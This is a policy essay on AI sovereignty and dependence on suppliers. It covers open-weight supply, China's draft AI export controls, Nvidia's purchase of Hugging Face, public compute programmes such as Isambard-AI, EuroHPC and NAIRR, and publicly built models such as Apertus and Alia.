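Sharing only the weights is fragile, because people who don't also share compute or data can't make a replacement when the supplier stops. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. It distinguishes five layers that people could hold in common: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Copying a dataset or model doesn't use it up, but somebody has to pay for hosting and maintenance. One of Ostrom's principles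 is that an arrangement is unstable if members can take without contributing. Open weights usually work that way, since millions of people can download a model and hardly any of them help pay for the next training run.

### Meta's change of course

Meta was the main supplier for governments that wanted a national model but didn't want to train one from scratch. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of such projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the index, reports that 23 of the index's 50 language-model projects are known to build on an existing open model. Some projects use several base models, so there are 36 disclosed uses in total. Meta's Llama accounts for 14, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and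 Chile have models built on Llama.

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark but kept the weights private. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". In Meta's internal tests, the model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied. Keeping the weights private would also help Meta sell access to the model, so it is hard to tell how much the safety findings influenced the decision.

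Meta published weights again in August with Muse Glimmer, the Hindustan Times reported, but in the spring anyone waiting for a successor to Llama had no way of knowing that it would. The Manhattan Institute complains that American open releases are voluntary and one-off, so developers can't plan around them. It proposes that laboratories publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests, and in return be able to cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law.

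### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the national list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among them. In July, the Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNAS (2026).

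Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026) checked which Chinese models would meet at least one.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 calculations in training | None as of 20 October; the largest took about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models |
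| Among the world's top ten in performance, use, safety or another measure | Depends on which rankings the ministries accept |

The first two tests give such different results largely because of the mixture-of-experts design. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights per token, so it would reach the first threshold after 10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion), or about 160 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.8 trillion weights for each token would reach it after about 6 trillion tokens. The parameter test covers both models, though ChinaTalk notes that a developer could keep a model just below 2 trillion parameters.

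The ranking test could cover much smaller models. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, gives the example of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter. Chinese state media cite OpenRouter's rankings as evidence of popularity abroad, so the ministries might accept them too.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it wouldn't apply to open weights that have already been released. ChinaTalk points out that this also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, during the consultation, though the date alone doesn't show that the company released it sooner because of the draft.

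Later open releases would qualify for an "automatic licence". Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper, promises "immediate approval upon filing". Colville notes that there is no procedure yet for automatic technology licences, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A wait of that length would hardly matter to users, but the licensing step would let the ministries delay or block a release. Colville expects them to concentrate on monitoring for now.

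Under the draft, foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and online services without an export licence. The draft would therefore restrict hosted access, which a provider can end, less than weights, which customers keep. It would also ban some exports, including certain tools for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies not to treat the draft's exemptions and automatic licences as already in force. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten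 Restrictions* (2026) says it is unclear which activities companies must register.

Some developers have already become more cautious. Luz Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had launched its newest Qwen flagship without weights, and that Tencent, like Moonshot, had reduced its new model's offensive cyber abilities before release. The draft may have contributed to Alibaba's decision, but Alderson had noticed months earlier that the company was offering some models only through its own service. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off supply now but has made clear that it can, which seems a fair reading of the draft.

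American policy could also reduce the supply of Chinese models. In November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Z.ai had allegedly delayed releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and that closed laboratories had made distillation harder. If both pressures continue, Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, according to the article.

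### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy for about $12.93 billion. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures reported in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site to harm rivals. Such inquiries don't prove wrongdoing and often don't lead to a lawsuit, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

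Nvidia has a good reason to keep the site full of models, since people need chips to run them. It would gain more by favouring models and tools that work best on its own chips, or by using the site's data to learn early what developers are adopting. Jensen Huang promised as Nvidia's chief executive that the site would stay open to rival chips and clouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. CNAS has since published an article about his exit, so someone else may have to keep that promise.

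If Nvidia broke it, developers could move their files to another site, but moving millions of users would be much harder. A famous model would easily survive the change because many people already have copies, but a small laboratory might struggle to find an audience elsewhere.

The purchase also supports the argument of Widder, Whittaker and West. Nvidia dominates AI chips, and in December 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. With Hugging Face, it would also own the main distribution site for open models. One company could then influence how people find those models and what they run them on, even if every model were free to download.

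### Exchanging one dependence for another

For countries outside the United States and China, the most capable open models also come from a foreign power. The Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe adopts Chinese models uncritically, it will replace one dependence with another. It finds that models from Mistral, the main European alternative, are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones and more expensive per token. Chinese models have spread among national projects. Consensus Drift counts one national project built on Qwen before 2025 and a new one in each quarter of that year, with two in Thailand, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Uganda.

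Relying on a closed American model is different from relying on Chinese open weights. A customer of a closed American provider can lose the service if the US government orders it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, the first time the United States had applied them to an AI model, and later reversed the decision. According to Lawfare, the day after the controls were imposed, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as free of borders. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. A city that runs such a model on its own machines depends on China for new versions, but it can keep using the one it has if the releases stop.

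Another, less reassuring Lawfare article compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China supplied to countries such as Ethiopia, which was almost free at first but useless without other, more expensive components. The comparison is weaker when a country runs Chinese weights on American chips or can switch hosts. Replacing a model is also usually easier than replacing a telephone network. The comparison is stronger where one supplier offers the whole package, and the Centre for Future Generations reports that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models with its own products in Africa.

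China's draft controls make dependence on future Chinese models more worrying. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026, took them as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models might be changing. A government that built its national model on Qwen could keep using it, but might have to start again from a different base model to get a better one. The Centre for Future Generations recommends using part of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement to support several European developers of open models. Its proposal would not require public bodies to buy open models where closed ones are clearly better.

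Several suppliers offer much less protection if one government can stop them all. Suppose three companies each have a 20% chance of stopping publication in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three stop is 0.8%. If they stop only when one ministry orders all of them to, it is 20%. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete, but they would all need licences from the same authorities for their largest models. An American open model such as Amazon's Ergo therefore adds more security than a fourth Chinese one would, even though it is further behind.

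## Public compute: who gets it and what it can buy

Governments have little say over whether Moonshot or Amazon publishes another model, but they can buy computers to run models already published, or rent time on someone else's. How far this frees anyone from the large providers depends on who gets computing time, how much is available and who supplies the chips.

### Four ways to provide it

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sorts public compute into four types. It draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts.

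The oldest kind of public compute is the general-purpose supercomputer, which a government owns and lends to scientists in many fields. Scientists have used the US Department of Energy's machines for weather forecasting and Covid-19 research, for example. A government that buys one has to guess years ahead what its users will need. Britain built its ARCHER2 supercomputer entirely from ordinary processors, which suit AI work poorly, and some people in the field now consider that the wrong choice.

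Other governments build machines specifically for AI with graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip used for most AI work. This avoids ARCHER2's problem, but few companies make suitable chips, and interviewees told Davies and Vipra that governments lose bargaining power when they buy only AI hardware. Buying these machines may therefore strengthen the companies that public compute was supposed to counter.

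A third approach links many small facilities, some public and some private. Chinese cities run their own data centres, and India's Open Cloud Compute is a platform for accessing very small private ones. Nobody has shown that such networks work at national scale with very large investments. Engineers also struggle to connect different kinds of chips over long distances, which matters much more for training a large model than for running many small jobs.

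Finally, a government can pay part of a user's bill at a commercial provider. Under the IndiaAI mission, as Davies and Vipra described it in early 2025, approved users, mostly researchers, non-profits and government bodies, choose the chips or cloud service they need and apply for a subsidy. The government avoids the risk of choosing the wrong hardware, but the money goes to existing providers, who keep control of the machines. At worst, according to some interviewees, the state ends up subsidising sales by large foreign companies to large domestic ones.

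Many programmes mix these approaches. The European Union, for example, plans to have private consortia build large data centres and to commit public money to buying computing time in them, so that lenders and investors can count on one big customer.

### How Britain allocates time on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is Britain's most powerful public computer. In summer 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on it. One GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. Running continuously, the machine's 5,448 chips provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year, so the offer was for up to about a sixth of its annual capacity.

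Under the *AI open access call*, researchers and developers from British universities, companies and public bodies could apply if their project was research or early development in one of the government's priority fields, such as medical research, fusion energy or AI for scientific discovery. A city council that only wanted to run an open-weight chatbot for its residents would not have qualified.

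Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use over six or twelve months. Spread over a year, the smallest award would keep fewer than six GPUs running continuously, and the largest about 160. The whole budget would cover five of the largest awards or 160 of the smallest.

UKRI checks that each application is eligible, then asks each applicant to score up to five other proposals. It rejects the application of anyone who misses the reviewing deadline. It divides applicants into pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor. Reviewers consider the project's fit with the priority fields, its ambition, its ethics, and whether the team has used GPUs before and now needs more of them.

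UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. Proposals in the top tier get computing time first, and UKRI uses a partial lottery to choose among those in the middle tier until the budget runs out. It may use a lottery in the top tier too. Officials from UKRI and the government's science department make the final decision.

Winners get computer time but no money, so they need another source of funding for salaries and data. Companies also have to pay a share of the project's cost, because British subsidy law limits what the state can give them. In a feasibility study with eligible costs of £1 million, a small firm can get at most £700,000 worth of free compute. The limit falls to £450,000 if the firm is developing something closer to a product. The government can pause anyone's access to make room for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements".

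The preference for teams that have already used GPUs makes sense for awards of this size, but it favours people already inside the system, a risk that Davies and Vipra raise about public compute in general. Britain has easier routes for newcomers. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists one for researchers, with up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, and another for small and medium-sized companies, with up to 20,000.

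American applicants to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) faced similar terms during its pilot phase. They wrote a three-page proposal and usually had an answer by the end of the following month, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They too had to bring their own research funding.

### What works now and what governments have promised

Far more capacity has been announced than is working. The table draws on four sources: the British government's page for its programme, *AI Research Resource*; a minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026); EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026); and a statement by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together.

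| Programme | Working in late 2026 | Promised | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI and a smaller machine, Zenith | Twenty times the capacity by 2030 | Up to £2 billion by 2030, including a general supercomputer in Edinburgh |
| EuroHPC | 12 supercomputers; 19 "AI factories" under way | Up to seven "gigafactories" | Up to €10 billion for the gigafactories |
| US NAIRR | Capacity lent by public bodies and more than 25 private partners | A permanent programme with a single portal | $35 million over five years for operations |

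The British machines had the same number of chips in April 2026 as in July 2025. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that the first growth came in June, when Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade of its older machine with about six times the performance. Hazell works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI and writes in a promotional tone. Most of the promised expansion depends on a £750 million machine due in 2030.

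Europe's AI factories, attached to its public supercomputers, give start-ups and smaller companies free support. The planned gigafactories would be far larger, but none exists yet. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, up to four smaller projects can each get €500 million from the EU over two phases, and up to three larger ones €1 billion each. Member states would match this €5 billion total. The first phase accounts for only €1 billion of the EU's share, and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion is committed so far. Most of the rest would come from the EU budget that starts in 2028. The €30 billion in the headline includes €20 billion that the Commission hopes to attract from private investors.

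In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire after two years, Government Executive (2026) reports. NSF instead set up a permanent operations centre in September 2026, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. That is about 360 a year in a country with thousands of universities and colleges. The new centre has $35 million, or $7 million a year, for coordination, a website, training and user support. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that this money can't pay for research or new infrastructure, so NAIRR's users still depend on the resources that agencies and companies are willing to lend.

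California is at an earlier stage. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a consortium to design a public cloud called CalCompute and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law did not fund any machines, and even the planning depended on a later budget decision.

### Could a public machine train a frontier model?

Consider a training run of 10^26 calculations, the size at which China's draft export rules would require a licence. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, a realistic rate for chips of Isambard-AI's generation.

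- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours.
- 69 million ÷ 2,160 hours in 90 days = about 32,000 chips.

Isambard-AI would need about 530 days to complete the run, with no one else using the machine. The largest award in the British call covers 2% of the run, and the whole call covers less than 12%.

The machine's advertised speed overstates how fast it could train a model. University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives its AI performance as more than 21 exaflops, or 2.1 × 10^19 calculations a second, which would finish the job in only 55 days. Figures like this describe peak speed on low-precision arithmetic. In a real training run, chips are idle much of the time because data or results from other chips haven't arrived, and much of the work needs higher precision.

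Europe's most powerful public AI factory could do the 10^26 calculations faster. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as that factory. Stan puts the requirement at 100,000 chips or more, which implies that the existing factory has roughly 25,000 to 33,000. With that many chips, it would take three to four months, again if nobody else used it. A finished gigafactory would take about a month, but 10^26 calculations may no longer be enough for a frontier model by the time one opens.

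ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training run up to October 2026 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a smaller target that Isambard-AI could reach in about 106 days. Britain therefore already owns enough chips for the final training run of a model on the scale of the best Chinese ones. But developers also use a lot of compute on experiments and failed attempts, and they need data and experienced staff.

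Glenn Lockwood, a former government contractor who now works in the AI infrastructure industry, doubts in *A critique of the call for public AI* that government laboratories could train frontier models. He would like to see a leading government supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion, rather than for a few steps to produce a paper. Parts fail constantly during long runs on thousands of chips, and he thinks commercial operators are far better at keeping such systems running. He writes that building a parallel public capacity to train frontier models "just makes no sense" at the prices involved.

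The spending figures support him on cost. Britain's £2 billion has to last until 2030, while Hazell reports that one cloud company, Nebius, pledged about £1.7 billion for British capacity by 2027. In the United States, Davies and Vipra counted hundreds of billions of dollars in pledges within the first weeks of 2025. Public programmes on today's budgets might occasionally train a good model, but they can't keep up with companies that train a new flagship every few months. The EU seems to partly accept this, since its Frontier AI Grand Challenge will fund only one project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

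### What smaller allocations buy

Most users want compute for smaller jobs than training a frontier model. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that researchers and start-ups mainly need a few GPUs for development work, along with software and people who can help them use it.

Running the best open-weight models is possible but takes a lot of compute. Serving Kimi K3 takes 64 chips in practice, or about 46,000 chip-hours a month. The smallest award in the British call would run it for a little over a month, and the largest would run two copies for a year. These awards are plenty for a research group studying how the model behaves, but far too small to run a public service for a country.

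Hazell says Doubleword, the company that predicted open models would stop lagging behind closed ones, runs models on Isambard-AI for 90 to 95% less than other leading providers. If that figure leaves out the cost of the machine, which taxpayers bought, it is a poor measure of what public hosting costs.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute. At six calculations per token for each weight, tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10^20 calculations. At the speed assumed above, that is about 290 chip-hours. A newcomer's award of 10,000 hours would cover more than thirty such runs, though a less experienced team might get only half the speed from the chips and so complete half as many.

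Safety research also fits within these limits. The British government's AI Security Institute used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute took part in the study. Researchers have also used the machine to study how to train secure AI agents and how easily someone can corrupt them. Such work may require training many small models or deliberately damaging one, which a researcher can't do through an ordinary customer account with a closed provider.

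Audits need even less compute, since an auditor mainly has to run a system many times and compare the results. One group is using Isambard-AI to look for skin-tone bias in apps that detect skin cancer. An auditor who has the weights and an allocation of public compute doesn't need the developer's permission or servers, so the developer can't end an embarrassing investigation by closing an account. Auditing a closed model still requires the developer's cooperation, however much public compute the auditor has.

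### Does the money go to the same companies?

Public compute is supposed to reduce dependence on a few firms, but governments buy it from those same firms. The partners in Britain's programme include AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia. After a trade deal with the United States, the European Commission signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with three American firms, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 European AI companies, wrote to the officials in charge about this risk in March 2026. Its letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, backed the gigafactories but urged the officials to protect European sovereignty when choosing who would build them.

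Companies that use public machines can also take most of the benefit, which Davies and Vipra call value capture. A company might train a model on free public chips and then sell it as a closed product. Governments could demand equity or a share of the profits, but Davies and Vipra found few that did. Governments more often require users to publish their results or adopt particular licences. These conditions suit the counterweight argument better than equity or profit-sharing, which only raise money for the government, because a published model gives everyone another option.

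One reply to the objection about suppliers is that a public buyer can spread its orders. Zenith uses AMD's chips, Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's, and Britain wants its 2030 machine to mix several kinds. Hazell reports that £400 million of the machine's budget is for specialised chips. That includes £150 million for an advance commitment to buy new chip designs for running models, and British start-ups could win those orders. This might help a few small chip designers survive, but it won't threaten Nvidia, and almost any new design would still need a factory such as TSMC's.

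The better reply is that control over how a machine is used matters separately from who sold it. Nvidia earns money when Bristol buys its chips, but it doesn't choose which researchers use them. The objection is stronger for vouchers, because the commercial provider keeps the hardware and at least some control over how it's used. Davies and Vipra conclude that public compute can't break up a concentrated market without competition law, such as rules that force dominant firms to let other companies' systems work with theirs.

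### Slow purchases and ageing machines

Governments traditionally took more than five years for each supercomputer purchasing cycle, which is slow compared with the growth of AI training. If the compute needed for a frontier training run triples every year, a machine that can complete one in four months today would need three years to complete a frontier run two years from now.

Isambard-AI shows that a government can move faster. The University of Bristol, which operates it, says the machine went from funding to full operation in under two years, compared with three to five for a typical machine of its size. It says the builders saved time by housing the machine in prefabricated units. The dates are easy to check.

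The gigafactories have fared worse. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, and EuroHPC JU later planned the formal call for "February 2026 or later". The call opened on 30 July 2026, with bids originally due on 12 November. By early November, the deadline for larger projects had moved to 3 December. EuroHPC JU then extended the deadline for smaller projects to 4 February 2027 to give all member states time to finish approving their budgets. Construction can start only after that, and the operators then have up to 18 months. The first sites may well open almost four years after the announcement.

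A 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposed that the US government own and run its own cloud infrastructure and models. Lockwood's main objection was that governments can't simply hire the experts they would need. He argued that competitive salaries might exceed the president's, that decisions by consensus are slow, and that ambitious staff dislike working in that environment. He also asked what would happen to a data centre full of GPUs when Congress fails to pass a budget. He thought the existing partnerships between public laboratories and companies work better than an all-government system would.

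His objections apply much more strongly to public frontier training than to the programmes that exist. Isambard-AI and NAIRR already rely on the kind of partnerships he defends, and a university needs far fewer specialists to keep a shared machine running than to compete with OpenAI. Old machines also keep some value, because a chip that is too slow for a frontier run can still fine-tune a model or test one for bias.

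### Favouritism and energy

A government that allocates compute can favour its friends. In Britain, officials choose the priority fields, help make the final decisions and can interrupt projects. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund also gives dedicated time on Isambard-AI to the companies it invests in. A minister could probably reward a well-connected start-up more easily through a fund like this than through peer review and a lottery.

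Davies and Vipra recommend that independent bodies, with members from universities, civil society and small firms, allocate computing time using published criteria. They also recommend waiting periods before officials can take jobs at companies they dealt with. These measures would help prevent ordinary favouritism, but they would do less to stop a government determined to abuse the system, because it could replace the bodies' members.

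Public machines also use electricity and water. Isambard-AI runs on renewable power, and the University of Bristol says that cooling adds only 6% to its energy use, compared with 90 to 100% for traditional air-cooled supercomputers. The chips still need power. The net effect on consumption depends on what users would have done otherwise. Moving a job from a commercial data centre adds little or nothing, but a job that the researcher could not have afforded elsewhere adds everything it uses. A programme that succeeds in widening access will mostly run jobs of this kind, so it will raise total consumption.

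### Which kinds of control it affects

Public compute has its greatest effect on access. Hazell reports that when the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched off that model and Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide. British firms that had started building on Fable 5 lost access overnight. A group running an open-weight model on Isambard-AI would have kept working.

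Public compute offers only limited protection. A British award lasts a year at most, and the government can pause it, so users depend on the government for access instead of a private company. A country without its own chip industry also has to import its next machine. An American export ban wouldn't disable the chips already in Bristol, but it could stop Britain from replacing them.

Public compute currently hardly affects prices. A group with a free allocation pays nothing for hosting, so h in the earlier formula falls to zero. With C = 10 and O = 9, the most a closed provider could charge that group falls from 1.5 to 1. But providers usually post one price for all customers, and a few hundred research teams a year are too few to change it. Providers wouldn't respond much unless the operators of public machines sold hosting cheaply to ordinary businesses, as those running the gigafactories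 might.

Public compute gives people some influence over what AI systems will do. Researchers can use public machines to fine-tune open models for purposes that companies neglect, and to find faults that developers are then held responsible for. Public bodies have also used these machines to train models from scratch, such as Apertus, though these models are a small part of what people use.

Public compute is a weak safeguard against the use of AI to gain political or military power, and it could make the problem worse. Independent researchers might use it to expose a surveillance system or a dangerous model. But the government owns or pays for the machines, and the reserved right to interrupt research for urgent national needs could be used for a crackdown as easily as for a pandemic response.

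## Models built and hosted by public bodies

Few people will ever apply for time on a public supercomputer, so a public body that wants to give everyone else an alternative to the big AI companies has to offer a finished service. That means choosing a model, keeping it running and answering requests. The public body can train the model itself, as Swiss public institutions have done, or use open weights released by someone else.

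### The public option

In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania define a public option as something the state provides at a set price while private firms keep selling their own versions. Their American examples include public schools, libraries and the parcel post. A private company that raises its prices or lets quality slip will lose customers to the public service, so the public service can hold prices down even for people who never use it. Customers can also leave the public service if it is bad, which gives its managers a reason to keep it good.

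The earlier price formula shows when this would matter for AI. In the first example, an open-weight model capped the closed provider's price at 1.5, but only because some host charged 0.5. Suppose instead that just two companies have enough chips to host the model, and both charge 2. The ceiling rises to 2 + 1 = 3, and a public host that charges only its costs of 0.5 brings it back to 1.5. If a dozen private hosts already charge 0.6, the public host lowers the ceiling only from 1.6 to 1.5. Hosts of popular open models compete fairly hard today, so the effect on prices would probably be small. The public host also needs spare capacity, because a customer on its waiting list can't credibly threaten to switch.

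Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, worry more about the government's dependence on private companies. They point to Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding his Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack, and ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a war. In their view, a public AI system would help even if only the government used it, because agencies could do the work themselves when contractors offered bad terms.

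### Three proposals

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) wrote for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that promotes public AI internationally, published a white paper. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) tried to turn both publications into advice for policymakers in their report *Public AI*, written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung.

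| Proposal | Who owns it | Who can use it | How the public controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | The state, from data centres to models | Government first, with room for outside researchers | Congress, courts, the press and independent oversight |
| Public AI Network | Any body that can keep it public for good | Everyone, free or at cost | A regulator or public institution, with citizens taking part in decisions |
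| Bertelsmann | A mixture of public, private and civic bodies | Everyone, through openly licensed parts | Public oversight, funding or production |

In the Vanderbilt plan, Sitaraman and Pascal would also regulate private companies like utilities. For example, they would bar cloud providers from developing models, much as American law once barred railways from owning the coal they carried.

State ownership doesn't guarantee public control. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes how members of the United Arab Emirates' royal families invest in AI projects while heading government agencies that can guide regulation. Sitaraman and Parek find it hard to tell in such a system whether an action serves the public or a few individuals. Yet they list the Emirates' Falcon model as a public option because the state funds and owns it. The other two proposals would be stricter,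 since both require some form of accountability to the public.

Sieker and colleagues assess how public an AI system is by asking whether outsiders can freely use and inspect it, whether it serves public goals, and whether the public has control over it. They then sort projects into six levels:

1. Parts that companies share, such as Meta's PyTorch.
2. Commercial platforms with a public purpose, such as Hugging Face.
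3. Public computers, such as the EU's AI factories.
4. Publicly provided parts, such as Mozilla's collection of voice recordings.
5. Complete open systems built on commercial computers, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo.
6. Complete systems built on public computers, such as Spain's Alia.

The levels partly measure how complete a system is, so OLMo ranks above the voice recordings even though Sieker and colleagues rate public control as high at level 4 and low at level 5, at least over computing. They also describe level 6 as free of commercial dependencies, which overstates Alia's independence because the supercomputer that trained it uses Nvidia chips.

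One paper argues that public policy shouldn't aim to compete with commercial systems, but it also calls for at least one fully open-source model that comes close to the best proprietary ones. A model that good would compete with commercial systems like Claude, even if its makers didn't intend it to.

### What public and non-profit developers have built

The table estimates training compute with the rule used earlier, six calculations per token for each weight.

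| Model | Developer | Largest version | Training tokens | Calculations | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, an international research collaboration | 176 billion weights | 366 billion | 4 × 10^23 | Jean Zay, France (public) |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1 × 10^24 | Google's Augusta |
| Alia (2025) | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 40 billion | About 9 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | MareNostrum 5, Spain (public) |
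| Apertus (2025) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Alps, Switzerland (public) |

More than a thousand researchers worked on BLOOM, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. Garrido-Merchán cites it as evidence that a collaboration can produce an openly licensed model on public supercomputers. But BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, was temporary, and no institution had a duty to train the next version. BLOOM soon fell behind newer models and is now mainly of historical interest.

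The Allen Institute isn't a public body, so voters have no say in what it builds, but some of its funding is public. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation pledged $75 million for its open models, and Nvidia pledged another $77 million. The institute publishes its models' weights, code and training data, and released Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, in November 2025. Alia has the more modest aim of meeting a need the market has not met, by supporting Spanish and four of Spain's co-official languages.

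Training Apertus took about sixteen times as much computation as training BLOOM. The largest version needed about 4.4 million chip-hours if the chips in Alps ran at the speed assumed for Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost about $11 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Isambard-AI could repeat the run in about five weeks if it ran no other jobs.

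In its developers' own tests, the first Apertus performed about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released 13 months earlier. The two models have the same number of weights and were trained on about the same amount of text. The Swiss team therefore seems to have been roughly as good as Meta's at this stage of the work, but more than a year behind. The largest Chinese training run up to October 2026 used only about three times as much computation as the Apertus run.

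The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July, nearly eleven months after the first release. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the new version handles more than text, accepts longer inputs and can reason through a problem before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published an open-weight reasoning model 18 months earlier. Lockwood complained that papers on public AI often contain ideas six months out of date, which he called an eternity in the industry. By that standard, nearly eleven months between releases is too long, though CSCS says the team plans regular updates.

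Moonshot released Kimi K3 a week before Apertus 1.5. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus, but uses only about 1.5 times as many per token. At 16 bits per weight, the larger Apertus takes up 140 gigabytes and runs on two or three H200 chips, while Kimi K3 in practice runs on 64. Apertus is therefore much easier to host, but it can't replace Kimi K3 on hard tasks. It probably doesn't further limit what companies can charge for closed models either, because Kimi and several good small models from companies already limit those prices.

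Apertus does not have to be near the frontier to be useful for jobs that a small model can do. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a version that a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned for the government of Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton. It is based on the smaller Apertus model, whose 8 billion weights fit on one good graphics card. The canton can do its own translation, and anyone who doubts the model can inspect what went into it.

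People without the hardware to run Apertus can use it through the Public AI Inference Utility, which offered version 1.5 to chatbot users and software developers on the day of its release. The service has a public purpose, but a non-profit runs it, and it relied on donated computing time when it launched in 2025. Donors can stop giving, so the service doesn't yet meet the Public AI Network's own requirement of permanent, sustainable funding.

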